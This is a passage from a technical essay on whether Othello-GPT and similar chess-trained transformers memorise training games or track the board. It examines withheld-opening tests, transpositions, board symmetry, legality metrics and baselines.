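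Ruoss and colleagues kept the overlapping positions in their test set because removing them would have made it less like ordinary chess. They argue that virtually every new game contains many unseen positions, and that this rules out memorisation. Walker and Lyons tested this by scoring their largest models separately on unseen prefixes and on unseen positions. The models reconstructed the complete position correctly 99.93% to 99.98% of the time in both cases, at most 0.02 percentage points below their scores on all human test games. Exact matches with the training data therefore contributed almost nothing to the overall scores. Walker and Lyons acknowledge that the models could still have relied on patterns common in human games, since an unseen position can look very much like a familiar one.

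### Definitions of memorisation

In the withheld-opening test, sequence memorisation is an explanation of how a model chooses its moves. Researchers studying memorisation in language models more often ask whether a model has stored a particular training example. A model could have stored thousands of games and still choose legal moves by some other method.

The verbatim definition counts an example as memorised if the model reproduces it when prompted. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that language models do this more often when they are larger, when the example appears more often in training and when the prompt is longer. For Othello-GPT, a researcher could supply the first 20 moves of a training game and check whether the model reproduces the next ten. With eight legal moves at each turn, a model choosing among them at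 random would match all ten about once in a billion attempts. The test would be much less useful at the end of a game, where a player may have only one legal move and any model that makes only legal moves would play it. Morris and colleagues make the same objection to verbatim definitions in general, pointing out that a model can answer an addition problem correctly without having seen it.

The C5 test rules out verbatim memorisation of whole games as the source of legal play after C5, but the model may still have memorised some of the D6, E3 or F4 games.

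Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that an example makes to the model's performance on that same example:

$$\text{mem}(x)=E[\text{score on }x \mid x\text{ in training}]-E[\text{score on }x \mid x\text{ not in training}]$$

Removing C5 games from training is a version of this comparison for five million games at once. If the test included all four openings and the two models did equally well on the other three, training on C5 games reduced the error rate on them by about 0.04 percentage points, or between 0 and 0.08 allowing for rounding. Counterfactual memorisation of the C5 games was therefore very small, at least as measured by legality. However, this compares only two training runs, and counterfactual memorisation is defined as an average over many.

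Morris and colleagues define memorisation by compression. Write $H(x\mid\theta)$ for the number of bits needed to encode a game $x$ with the help of a reference model $\theta$, which represents the process that generates the games. If $\hat\theta$ is the trained model, then the information it has stored about that particular game is

$$\text{mem}_U(x)=H(x\mid\theta)-H(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta)$$

The perfect reference model for random Othello games is known. It gives each of the $K$ legal moves a probability of $1/K$ and encodes a game in about 180 bits. If Othello-GPT encoded a training game in 150 bits, it would have memorised 30 bits of that game. The roughly 90 bits between 272 and 180 come from knowing the rules, and Morris and colleagues would count them as generalisation.

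A withheld-opening test doesn't measure memorisation in this sense. The C5 games were withheld from training, so the model has no stored information about individual ones, and the top-1 error rate ignores the probabilities that the calculation needs. To measure it, a researcher would have to compare $1/K$ with the probabilities that Othello-GPT gives to the moves in its training games.

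## Why a withheld opening does not withhold its positions

Some of the positions in the withheld C5 games also come up in games that begin with D6, E3 or F4. Li and colleagues concede this in the footnote mentioned earlier, but reply that the network is given only moves. In one version of the footnote, they also argue that a model that memorised by board state instead of by move list would support their hypothesis that the model represents the board.

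### One position by two move orders

The shortest example takes three moves. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. In both of the following move orders, only the disc on D5 changes colour, and it does so three times.

| Ply | C5, C6, D6 | D6, C6, C5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Black) | C5 traps D5 against E5 and turns it black | D6 traps D5 against D4 and turns it black |
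| 2 (White) | C6 traps D5 against E4 and turns it white | C6 traps D5 against E4 and turns it white |
| 3 (Black) | D6 traps D5 against D4 and turns it black | C5 traps D5 against E5 and turns it black |

The move orders C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both leave Black with C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5, and White with C6 and E4. It is then White's turn, and the only legal moves are C4 and E6. A withheld C5 game can therefore reach a position found in the training data by ply 3. In random games that open with D6, White replies C6 a third of the time, and Black then plays C5 a quarter of the time, so about 550,000 of the 20 million games in the skewed training set pass through this position. One in twelve of the withheld C5 games also passes through it. Every later position in those C5 games could also occur in a D6 game, because the same moves can follow.

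### How many positions the other openings reach

*Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) gives 54 positions at ply 3, compared with 56 move sequences. The totals differ because two positions can each be reached by two sequences. One is the position above, and the other is its 180-degree rotation, which both E3, F3, F4 and F4, F3, E3 produce. *Number of Othello positions with unique realization at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) counts the positions that only one sequence can produce. Together, these lists show how quickly different branches of the game tree reach the same positions.

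| Ply | Distinct positions | Move orders per position | Sequences whose position has no other move order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 1.04 | 93% |
| 5 | 1,288 | 1.08 | 85% |
| 7 | 42,614 | 1.3 | 61% |
| 9 | 1,743,560 | 1.7 | 36% |
| 11 | 80,209,268 | 2.6 | 17% |
| 13 | 3,772,081,046 | 4.9 | 6% |

In the table, 64% of sequences at ply 9 lead to a position that another order of moves also reaches. That other order may begin with the same first move, so at most 64% of C5 sequences end in a position that a D6, E3 or F4 game could reach.

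The training games also don't necessarily include every position they could have reached. If all positions at a given ply were equally likely, 20 million games would include about 81% of the positions in an ordinary test at ply 10, 22% at ply 11 and 4% at ply 12. The later figures should be somewhat higher, because positions with many move orders come up more often. Still, by ply 13 almost every position is new to the model, with or without a withheld opening.

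Together, these two limits give a rough estimate for the C5 test. The model makes about ten of its 59 predictions in an ordinary test game from positions that occurred in training, compared with at most about three in a C5 game. Removing the C5 games therefore also removed most of their early positions, though Li and colleagues had only set out to remove the move lists.

The first three moves are the clearest case. As shown earlier, if the test included all four openings, the model's top choice was legal after all 18 prefixes of up to three moves that begin with C5. Only one of these prefixes (C5, C6, D6) leads to a position that appeared in any training game. A model that worked out the position and looked it up in a table of training positions would have found no entry for the other 17.

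### Recognising a position without tracking it

A model can treat the sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 as the same without knowing the colour of any disc. It only needs to track which squares each player has filled and ignore the order of the moves. That summary is much simpler than a board and gives the right answer here, so memory for board states doesn't necessarily support the hypothesis that the model represents a board.

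A model that stored only which squares were filled and who filled them would give the wrong answer in some positions. For example, in the sequences C5, C4, F3, E6 and C5, E6, F3, C4, Black plays C5 and F3 and White plays C4 and E6. D4 is white and E5 is black after the first sequence, but their colours are reversed after the second, because White's first reply flipped a different disc and no later move flipped it back. Black has five legal moves after the first sequence (B4, C3, C6, E3 and E7) and seven after the second (B4, C3, C6, D6, E7, F5 and F6), but the model would have to give the same answer for both.

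If a model did well on C5 games by matching them with training games that had the same moves in a different order, this would show that it had some representation beyond the list of moves, but not that it represented the board. Tests that compare a model's answers after two move orders that reach the same position have the same problem, unless they also include pairs that look alike but differ in colour.

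### The missing quarter is a mirror image

The two reflections and the half-turn that carry C5 to the other openings, mentioned earlier, pair the four openings as follows:

- Reflecting the board in the diagonal from A8 to H1 swaps C5 with D6, and E3 with F4.
- Reflecting it in the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps C5 with E3, and D6 with F4.
- Turning it by 180 degrees swaps C5 with F4, and D6 with E3.

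The rules are the same in every direction, so every game that begins with C5 has a counterpart in each of the other three branches. A contributor called syzygy points out in the 2025 forum thread *Symmetry for 8x8 board games* that Black has only one first move, but can make it in four ways. In the same thread Richard Delorme, who wrote the Othello program Edax, counts symmetrical positions as one. He gets one position after the first move, then 3, 14, 60 and 322, which is about a quarter of Brobecker's totals. Under this count, withholding C5 removes no positions.

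The choice of withheld opening also makes no difference. One version of Li and colleagues' paper lists the openings as C4, D3, E6 and F5, with C4 withheld. This is the same experiment on a board with the centre colours swapped.

Because of this symmetry, the C5 games have the same numbers of legal moves, forfeited turns and awkward late positions as the D6 games, at the same frequencies. If a model made more mistakes on C5 games, the reason could not be that those games are harder. The other three branches therefore provide a perfectly matched comparison, and reporting the four error rates separately would take no extra work. But the symmetry also means that the test cannot show how the model copes with an arrangement of discs that, even with the board turned round, is unlike anything in training.

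How much this matters depends on whether the model can use the symmetry. The input does not help, and reflecting a game in the A8–H1 diagonal changes most of the symbols. To apply its D6 games to a C5 game, the model would have to reflect every move, find the legal replies and reflect them back. The training games do contain the information it would need, because the D6, E3 and F4 openings are also related by symmetry and together illustrate all three symmetry operations.

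Experiments on other models give mixed evidence. The most favourable comes from *MetaOthello*, which trained one transformer on ordinary Othello and on a copy with the square symbols scrambled. Directions inside the model that stood for the same board feature in the two versions had an average similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 is identical. A single rotation of one set raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. This shows that a transformer can use one internal structure for two labellings of the squares, and a reflection of the board is also a relabelling. But the model trained on 20 million games in each version, and it never had to play a relabelled game that it had not seen, which is what C5 would require.

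Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, tested the use of symmetry more directly, though in tic-tac-toe. They trained three small general-purpose language models to choose moves, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The game has 5,478 legal positions, which form 765 groups of symmetrical boards. In one version, they split the positions between training and testing at random, so a test board's mirror image could appear in training. In the other, they kept each group entirely in training or entirely in testing. Their strongest model chose the best move on 74% of test boards with the random split and 71% with the split by groups, so having the mirror images in training helped very little. The models chose corresponding moves on symmetrical boards 56.7% of the time for groups they had trained on and 57.7% for groups they had not.

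These results suggest that transformers don't learn board symmetry easily, although some of the inconsistency may come from boards with several equally good moves, and the models read a description of the board instead of a list of moves. In chess, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly suggests that language models evaluate rotated boards less accurately because a transformer without built-in symmetry may treat the two versions of a position as unrelated inputs. If Othello-GPT is like these models, the C5 games were more novel to it than the board's symmetry implies, but nobody seems to have checked. One way to check would be to see whether its rare mistakes appear in mirrored form in all four branches, as they should tend to if the model relied on symmetry.

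### What this does to the rival explanations

Li and colleagues correctly reply that transpositions and mirror images do not help a model recall whole prefixes, because the move orders C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 are different lists of symbols.

If a model's recall is loose enough to tolerate swapped moves, it can match C5, C6, D6 to a stored D6, C6, C5 game. Both sequences reach the same position, so any move it copies from there will be legal. At most about three predictions per C5 game could benefit from an identical position, so this adds little to what the model could already get from the close resemblance between C5 and D6 games. A model that copied from similar games would still face dozens of positions for which no training game has the right answer.

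Removing games that open with C5 does little to stop the model from learning local heuristics, because Black still plays C5 in other games, as early as ply 3 in some that open with D6. The model therefore still sees plenty of examples of a shortcut such as "if Black has just taken C5 and the discs to its right were white, mark them as black". It combines information about which square was played with information about when, and it has learned about both C5 and first moves, though never from a game in which C5 was the first move.

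A model that tracks state by updating the board move by move gains little from the overlap in positions, because it doesn't need to have seen a position before.

### Withholding positions

A simple precaution is to leave the familiar part of the game out of the score. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) ignores the first five moves of each game when measuring how often a chess model predicts a human player's next move, to reduce the effect of memorised openings. In random Othello, ignoring the first twelve plies would remove nearly all predictions from familiar positions. But it would also remove the part of the game where withholding C5 makes a difference, so the test would have no advantage over an ordinary one.

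A stricter design removes every game that passes through a given position. Pleiss and colleagues similarly measure a chess position's familiarity by pooling all the games that reach it, in any move order. For the position after C5, C6, D6, this design would remove one in 24 random Othello games. Also removing games that reach the same position rotated by 180 degrees would double that share.

Testing many positions at once does not require many more games. Suppose a researcher withholds a random 1% of the positions at each ply from 5 to 12. About 92% of random games avoid all of them, so the researcher would need to generate just under 22 million games to get a training set of 20 million. If the researcher also treats symmetrical positions as one, as Nagar and Tan did, no withheld position would have a mirror image in training. Good results would then rule out recall of positions at the plies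 where the model could have relied on it, but not heuristics, because an unseen position can consist entirely of familiar local arrangements.

Removing a position from the training games also removes the moves that lead to it. After D6, C6, Black can legally play B6, C5, E3 or F4, but if the position after C5 is missing from training, the games show only the other three. The best predictor of those games therefore gives C5 a probability of zero, even though the move is legal. Researchers should score the moves that follow a withheld position, and not count it as a failure of generalisation when the model avoids moving into one. Li and colleagues' test doesn't have this problem, because the model never has to predict the first move.

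Another Othello design would withhold one type of second move. White has three replies to each opening, but there are only three distinct positions at ply 2 if symmetrical positions are counted as one. Withholding the sequences C5 C6, D6 C6, E3 F3 and F4 F3 would eliminate one of these positions and all its mirror images. This would remove a third of the games, so the researcher would have to generate 30 million to keep 20 million. The test games would then begin with a position that is new even after the board is rotated or reflected, and both move orders in the ply-3 example would also be withheld. Later positions could still overlap with those that follow White's other replies.

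### Openings without a mirror image

No reflection or rotation leaves chess's starting position unchanged. A left-to-right reflection would swap the king and queen, and *Beyond Accuracy* notes that such a reflection preserves the rules only in positions without castling rights. The branches that follow White's twenty first moves therefore have no exact mirror images among them. In randomly generated games, withholding one first move would remove only 5% of the data.

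Transpositions are a bigger problem in chess than in Othello. Byrne (2004), in *unique positions at 9 ply*, counts 5,362 positions at ply 3 and about 96 million at ply 7. OEIS's *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply* gives 8,902 and about 3.2 billion move sequences at the same plies. At ply 7, an average of 33 move orders lead to each chess position, compared with 1.3 in Othello. A knight move and a pawn move on opposite sides of a chessboard usually don't affect each other, so players can make them in either order. In Othello every move flips discs, so changing the order often changes the colours or makes a move illegal.

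If a researcher withheld d2d4 as a first move, training games could still reach many of the same positions by starting with g1f3 and playing d2d4 later. Swapping the colours creates further overlap. The board after e2e3 e7e5 e3e4 is the same as after e2e4 e7e5, except that Black is to move, so the two positions are equivalent with the colours swapped. A useful chess version of the test would therefore have to remove positions as well as first moves, which would discard much more than 5% of the training data. It would also need a second model trained on all the openings, because chess openings lead to positions of different difficulty and there is no matched opening for comparison.

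### Withholding patterns and combinations of rules

None of these designs is a strong test of whether a model relies on local heuristics. A strong test has to withhold something local, such as a particular arrangement of black and white discs on a few neighbouring squares, so that the model cannot learn a shortcut tied to that arrangement during training. If the model still chose legal moves when the arrangement appeared, it would probably be applying something closer to the general rule for outflanking.

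The size of the pattern is difficult to choose. If filled squares were equally likely to be black or white, a given colouring of three squares would match one late position in eight, and the researcher would have to discard a large share of all games. A colouring of eight squares would match only one in 256, so far fewer games would be lost, but the remaining games would still contain all the smaller parts of the pattern, and the model could practise heuristics that look at only two or three squares.

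Withholding a combination of rules avoids some of this. In chess, a researcher could remove only the training games that contain both castling and an en passant capture, keep those that contain just one, and test the model on positions that arise after both have happened. A good result would show that the model can combine two rules it had learned separately. Removing a rule altogether is a harsher test, and researchers have tried something like it by training a chess model without promotion positions. A failure there is harder to interpret, because a model can't learn that a rule exists from games that never use it.

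## Measuring legality: what is counted and against what baseline

Each of these tests summarises a model's play as a percentage of legal moves. For Othello-GPT, that percentage comes from the top-1 error rate. gjm, who wrote *Large language models learn to represent the world*, notes in the comments that this error rate isn't the same as how accurately the model separates legal moves from illegal ones.

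### One position, several scores

Toshniwal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess position. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. They give a model these moves followed by the symbol f1, and it predicts the bishop's destination. A prediction of g1 may mean that the model doesn't represent the piece as a bishop, while g2 may mean that it doesn't represent the white pawn on that square.

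Suppose two models spread their probability as follows (the numbers are invented).

| End square | Legal? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| b5 | Yes | 70% | 10% |
| c4 | Yes | 20% | 10% |
| d3 | Yes | 1% | 10% |
| e2 | Yes | 0.5% | 10% |
| a6 | Yes | 0.5% | 10% |
| g2 | No | 5% | 0.8% |
| g1 | No | 3% | 0.8% |
| The other 57 squares together | No | 0% | 48.4% |

Both models pass on top-1 legality.

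In a position with $R$ legal moves, R-precision is the share of the model's $R$ most probable moves that are legal. This position has five legal moves. Model A's top five are b5, c4, g2, g1 and d3, three of which are legal, so its R-precision is 60%. Model B scores 100%.

A third measure is the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves,

$$m=\sum_{y\ \text{illegal}} p(y\mid \text{prefix})$$

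which is 8% for Model A and 50% for Model B. Model B ranks the moves perfectly, but half the moves drawn at random from its probabilities would be illegal.

Training acts on $m$ much more directly than on the other two scores. If a model gives probability $m$ to illegal moves and otherwise divides its probability exactly as the best predictor would, its loss in that position exceeds the minimum by $-\ln(1-m)$, which is roughly $m$ when $m$ is small. Training would therefore still favour lowering Model A's $m$ after its top choice had become legal.

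The best predictor of random games gives every legal move the same probability, so a good model of such games should do well on all three measures. In human games, few players would put the bishop on a6, where a pawn can take it for nothing. A model that has hardly ever seen such a move may rank it below an illegal one and score lower on R-precision, even if it has learned how bishops move.

The fourth measure is whether a model can finish a game by itself. Researchers usually sample each move from the model's probabilities, since always taking the top move would produce the same game from a given start. The score therefore depends on $m$ and not just on the top choice.

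In *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)*, Miller Noever and Noever (2022) scored models this way. They fine-tuned the small version of the general-purpose language model GPT-2 on 20,000 championship Othello games. Its games reached between 13% and 71% of their full length before an illegal move, and the longest lasted 43 of 60 moves. The larger GPT-3, which was only given a written prompt, reached at most 27 moves. A model with an error rate of 5.17% per move, like the Othello-GPT trained on human games, would play 43 legal moves in a row about one time in ten.

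These counts need some caution. Miller Noever and Noever print one GPT-3 game and place its illegal move at turn 26 of 30, but White also moves illegally in turn 6 by playing F4, a square it had already played in turn 3.

### From moves to games

If a model makes mistakes independently at a rate $e$ over the 59 predictions in a full Othello game, the share of games with at least one mistake is

$$1-(1-e)^{59}$$

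| Error rate per prediction | Average errors per game | Games with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 0.02% | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.59 | 45% |
| 5.17% | 3.1 | 96% |

The first row gives Othello-GPT's error rate on random games, the second its rate after the removal of C5, and the fourth its rate on human games. The third row shows how much rounding can hide. Singh and colleagues correctly describe Othello-GPT's accuracy as "over 99%", but a model that was right exactly 99% of the time would make a mistake in nearly half its games.

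Mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If some games are much harder than others, mistakes will cluster in them and fewer games will contain one. If some stages of the game are harder than others, by the same amount in every game, slightly more games will contain one. This hardly matters for the small error rates, because the share of games with an error cannot exceed 59 times the error rate, or 0.59% for the first row. For 5.17% it could matter a lot. At the extreme, a model that got every prediction wrong in one game in twenty and none wrong in the rest would have almost the same error rate.

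The conversion also assumes that the model reads a real game up to each prediction. Li and colleagues scored Othello-GPT this way, so a mistake at move 20 doesn't affect the input at move 21. A model that continues its own game may reach positions unlike those it was trained on.

### Toshniwal and colleagues' chess study

In 2021, the year before Othello-GPT, Toshniwal and colleagues published what is still one of the more careful studies of the kinds of illegal move a model makes. They randomly chose 200,000 of about 2.5 million human games for training, and drew smaller training sets of 50,000 and 15,000 from those. Their network has the same design as small GPT-2, with 12 layers and 85 million weights, but they trained it from scratch on chess. It reads each move as two symbols, so f1b5 becomes f1 and b5.

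The test used 1,000 prefixes, each 51 to 100 plies long, from a separate set of games. None of the prefixes appeared in the training data. The model had to complete a move from one of two kinds of prompt.

The first kind of prompt gives the start square of a piece and asks for its end square, as with the bishop on f1. The piece is either the one the player moved next or another, chosen at random, that could legally move. The second kind gives a piece type and asks for a square where a piece of that type stands. After the same six plies, the prompt N (for knight) has two correct answers, f3 and b1. Ordinary UCI has no symbols for piece types, so Toshniwal and colleagues trained additional models on games with the piece type inserted before a random 15% or 25% of the moves. They inserted none in the test prefixes, so the model had to work out the pieces itself.

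| Prompt and score | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| End square, piece that moved: top-1 legality | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| End square, piece that moved: R-precision | 61.1% | 80.6% | 85.6% |
| End square, another piece: top-1 legality | 65.5% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| End square, another piece: R-precision | 57.7% | 78.5% | 83.8% |
| Start square, type that moved: top-1 legality | 91.3% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
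| Start square, another type: top-1 legality | 89.3% | 98.6% | 99.6% |

With 200,000 training games, the model almost always located the pieces correctly and usually predicted a legal destination square for a given piece. It was much worse at identifying all of the piece's legal destinations. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the training games, in which people play sensible moves and leave many legal ones unplayed. They give the same reason for the lower scores on randomly chosen pieces, some of which have legal moves but no sensible ones.

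The 97.7% is not comparable with Othello-GPT's 99.99%. The prompt makes the task easier because it already includes half of the move and guarantees that the piece has a legal move. But a prompt for a random piece may also make the task harder, by forcing the model to complete a move it would never have started.

The steep rise in legality with the number of games supports the earlier suggestion that too little data caused the high error rate of the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen (2024) starts from the same hypothesis in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*. A larger network didn't make up for missing data. When trained on 15,000 games, a network with twice as many layers found a legal end square for the piece that moved 67.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the smaller network. When trained on 200,000 games, it did slightly better than the smaller network,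 at 98.2%.

When Toshniwal and colleagues limited the model's attention to the last 50 symbols, or 25 plies, legality for the piece that moved fell from 92.9% to 86.0% with 50,000 training games. This is evidence against the idea that recent moves alone explain the score, although the model still reached 86% with this limit.

### What kinds of mistakes the chess model made

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal end squares into three kinds of error, apart from a few squares that no piece could have reached.

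| Mistakes in 1,000 prompts | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games | 200,000 games, another piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This type of piece doesn't move that way | 168 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Another piece blocks the path | 48 | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| The move leaves the player's own king in check | 40 | 25 | 12 | 49 |

Mistakes about the type of piece almost disappeared with more data. The other two kinds, which both depend on several pieces, fell more slowly. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may be mimicking the clear paths and safe kings in its training games instead of learning a general procedure for checking them. Such mimicry would be a local heuristic in the terms used here.

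The blocked-path errors fit that suggestion. These moves were longer on average than legal ones, and rooks accounted for 17 of the 26 when the prompt named a random piece. A shortcut such as "rooks can usually slide along this file" would fail most often over long distances, but so would board tracking with occasional errors, because a longer path has more squares on which the model could be wrong about a piece. The error counts show where the model was weak, but they don't distinguish between these two explanations.

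### Legality at different points in a game

An average over a whole game can hide worse performance in the middle. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* tests an Othello model trained on human games on 1,000 random games. It cuts each game off at different lengths, so the same games supply every point on the curve of legality against game length. Average legality is 95%, but the model does worse than that after about 10 to 30 moves and better before and after. The 88% legality after 15 moves, mentioned earlier, comes from this curve.

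On human games, the same model's error rate was 5.17%, practically the same as its 5% average on random ones. The 12% error after 15 moves therefore shouldn't be attributed entirely to unfamiliar games, since the model's error may have risen similarly at that point in familiar ones. Breaking down the error on human games by ply would settle this.

The same work gives a reason to expect some variation. There are few legal moves at the start, then more, then fewer as the board fills up. The late-game recovery is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that only avoids occupied squares has fewer and fewer empty squares where it could make an illegal move.

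For chess, the test uses the model from Toshniwal and colleagues and random games of 10 to 40 moves. Accuracy falls steadily as the games get longer, without the recovery found in Othello. Errors in tracking the board could build up in this way, but random chess positions also look less and less like human ones as the game goes on, and either cause would produce the same curve. (The paper gives 2.9 million as the number of training games for this model. Toshniwal and colleagues give that as the size of the database and trained on at most 200,000 games.)

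### What the scores should be compared with

The untrained network that Li and colleagues use for comparison is a weak baseline because its error rate of 93.29% is worse than chance. Positions in random Othello games have about eight legal moves on average, so a program that picked one of the 60 playable squares at random should make a legal move around 13% of the time, compared with 6.71% for the untrained network. An untrained network can do worse than chance because its arbitrary weights make it pick some squares more often than others, and those squares may already be occupied.

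Several better baselines would take very little compute to run. Neither Li and colleagues nor *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* reports any of them, but we can estimate roughly how some would do.

A baseline that picks an empty square at random is right 5% of the time after the first move, when three of the 59 empty squares are legal. After eleven moves, the counts of move sequences given earlier imply about nine legal moves among 49 empty squares, or 19%. If only one empty square is left and a move is still to come, the baseline is always right.

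One baseline is to pick at random from the empty squares next to a disc. After E3, three of these 14 squares are legal, so this rule would be right 21% of the time. After the opening E3, D3, the example given earlier, it would be right 36% of the time.

**Move frequencies.** An n-gram model would predict the move that most often followed the last few moves in the training games. There are at most 60 × 59 × 58 × 57, or 11.7 million, possible sequences of four different moves. Twenty million games would supply nearly a hundred examples of each on average, which is plenty of data. The model's score is hard to guess without running it. It would not use earlier moves, so it would often choose squares that the players had filled long before.

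The work on causal models counts n-grams of two to six moves to check how often the last few moves of a game occur in the human training games, not to choose moves. It finds that the last few moves of random games are much rarer there than those of human games.

Othello-GPT's 0.01% error rate is far lower than the first two rules could achieve, at least until the end of the game, so the missing baselines are unlikely to overturn the result on random games. They matter more for a score like 88% or 95%, because a few shortcuts together might explain much of it. A useful baseline would combine these shortcuts, for instance by using move frequencies but excluding occupied squares and squares with no neighbouring disc.

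In chess, Toshniwal and colleagues use random choice among the legal answers as a baseline for predicting the player's actual move. For end squares, random legal choices match the player 19.6% of the time, and the model trained on 200,000 games does so 52.0% of the time. Because every random choice is legal, this comparison measures the model's grasp of strategy and can't be used to assess legality.

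The error categories suggest a baseline for legality. On an empty board, 25 squares are reachable from f1 by at least one type of piece. The bishop in the example can legally move to five of them, so a random choice among the 25 would be legal 20% of the time. A bishop could reach seven squares on an empty board, including those five, so a model that knew only the type of piece and guessed among the seven would be right 71% of the time. The percentage would be different in other positions, particularly crowded ones, but 71% is a more informative starting point than zero for judging a score of 97.7%.

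### Rules that seldom apply

An average error rate weights each rule by how often it comes up. If a model always fails in a situation that accounts for a share $q$ of its predictions, those failures add only $q$ to its error rate. Othello-GPT could get a rule wrong every time and still have an error rate of 0.01%, as long as the rule mattered only once in 10,000 predictions, or about once in 170 games.

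In the chess study, this kind of averaging hides a serious weakness in one model. When the prompt named a random piece, the model trained on 200,000 games left its own king in check in 49 of 968 cases, or 5%. Toshniwal and colleagues then separated these cases by whether the king was already in check and whether the prompt named the king.

| Situation | Illegal moves | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| In check, prompt names the king | 2 | 20 |
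| In check, prompt names another piece | 16 | 33 |
| Not in check, prompt names the king | 31 | 296 |
| Not in check, prompt names another piece | 0 | 619 |

A player in check who moves a piece other than the king has to block the check or capture the piece that gives it. The model failed to do this in nearly half of the 33 cases. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, but it is clearly far above 5%. Some of these prompts were hard. In one, the only legal move for Black's queen was to block the check on c7, where it could be captured, and the model chose c6. For pieces that players actually moved, the model failed in 7 of 26 such cases.

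Toshniwal and colleagues never prompt for a pawn, so their scores do not cover promotion or en passant captures. They also give no separate score for castling, which usually happens well before ply 51. Karvonen lists all three among the rules his chess model learned from five million games, but a model that can castle legally may not do so reliably.

In Othello, the rare rule is the forfeited turn. Othello-GPT has no symbol for a forfeit, so the only way to tell whether it accounts for one is to check whether it then predicts a move for the correct player. Li and colleagues' error rates combine these predictions with all others, and the small replication described earlier excluded games with forfeits.

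Commenters on *Large language models learn to represent the world* disagreed about how much such cases matter. Vaniver suggested that several sets of rules might fit expert Othello games equally well, because there are many legal moves that experts never play. Another commenter gave the example of promotion in chess. A learner who only watched grandmasters would need to see pawns become rooks, bishops and knights as well as queens, and to work out that a pawn can't become a king, that promotion is compulsory and that it happens only on the last rank. The commenter guessed that this would take far more than 1,000 games, and argued that a strict critic could fairly say that anyone who missed one of these details hadn't fully learned chess.

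gjm replied that this could not explain the 5.17% error rate. A model that wrongly believed only good moves to be legal would still choose a legal move every time. The reply is right, and it exposes a blind spot in the top-1 score, which penalises a model for making an illegal move but never for overlooking a legal one. A chess model that had no idea it could capture en passant would simply play something else. R-precision would at least register the omission, provided that the model ranked an illegal move above the missing capture.

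A model that hasn't learned a rare rule can still make illegal moves later as a result. An en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that isn't in the notation, and castling moves a rook although UCI gives only the king's squares. A model that missed either change would have the wrong board position from then on.

As the commenter who raised promotion also pointed out, errors are hard to interpret because a model might know the rules perfectly but apply them to a board it has reconstructed incorrectly from the moves. The commenter predicted that a model given the full position would make far fewer illegal moves, and would fail only in very strange cases. If so, even the 0.01% error rate might reflect the difficulty of tracking the board from moves alone more than gaps in the model's knowledge of Othello's rules.

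A better test would choose positions according to the rule they test instead of sampling them from ordinary games. About 300 examples without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that a model fails less than 1% of the time. A program can quickly generate that many positions that follow a forfeit or have castling available. The castling test should also include positions in which the king has moved and returned to its original square. Castling is then illegal even though the pieces are in place, so a model that always castles when the squares are clear would get it wrong.

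## Whether legal play shows that a model tracks the board

A model that tracks the board incorrectly can still choose legal moves if its mistakes don't affect the moves it chooses. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that perfectly predicting the legal moves after every prefix is enough to show that a model has recovered the rules of a game. They also give an example in which nearly perfect prediction is no evidence of this.

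### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Write $L(q)$ for the set of all legal continuations from a position $q$, of any length, and $L_m(s)$ for the continuations that a model would produce after a prefix $s$. The model has recovered the game if

$$L_m(s)=L(q)\quad\text{for every position } q \text{ and every prefix } s \text{ leading to it}$$

Vafa and colleagues show that a model is right about which continuations are legal exactly when, after every prefix, it gives some probability to every legal next move and none to any illegal one. A continuation is legal if each of its moves is legal when played, so a model that is right about every next move is right about every continuation. Conversely, a single move is itself a continuation, so a model that is right about every continuation is right about every next move.

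The top-1 error rate is a much weaker test than this. It covers only one move per prefix, and only the prefixes in the test, so even a rate of zero would not meet the condition. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) concentrates on one half of the condition, soundness, which means that a model produces only legal sequences. A single counterexample disproves soundness, so the method searches for legal chess sequences after which a model predicts an illegal move, instead of averaging over ordinary games.

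Vafa and colleagues invented a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show how little a nearly perfect score can mean. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold $n$ discs each, until the board is full. Getting four in a row doesn't win the game. A move is legal if its column still has room, so the position is just the number of discs in each column.

Now take a model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the earlier moves were. It has no information about the board. Each column can hold anything from 0 to $n$ discs, which makes $(n+1)^7$ positions, and in $n^7$ of them no column is full. The share of positions in which every move is legal is therefore

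$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7$$

On a Connect-4 board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, no column is full in 99.3% of the possible combinations of column heights. In those positions every column is a legal move, so a model is certain to play legally even if it doesn't track the board. With the usual six rows, the share is only 34%.

Legal moves are much harder to guess in Othello, as the estimates for simple baselines showed, but some positions that differ still have the same legal moves. For example, Black has the same five legal moves (F3, F4, F5, F6 and F7) after C5, E6 as after D6, E6. Checking whether the next move is legal therefore cannot show whether a model distinguishes these two positions.

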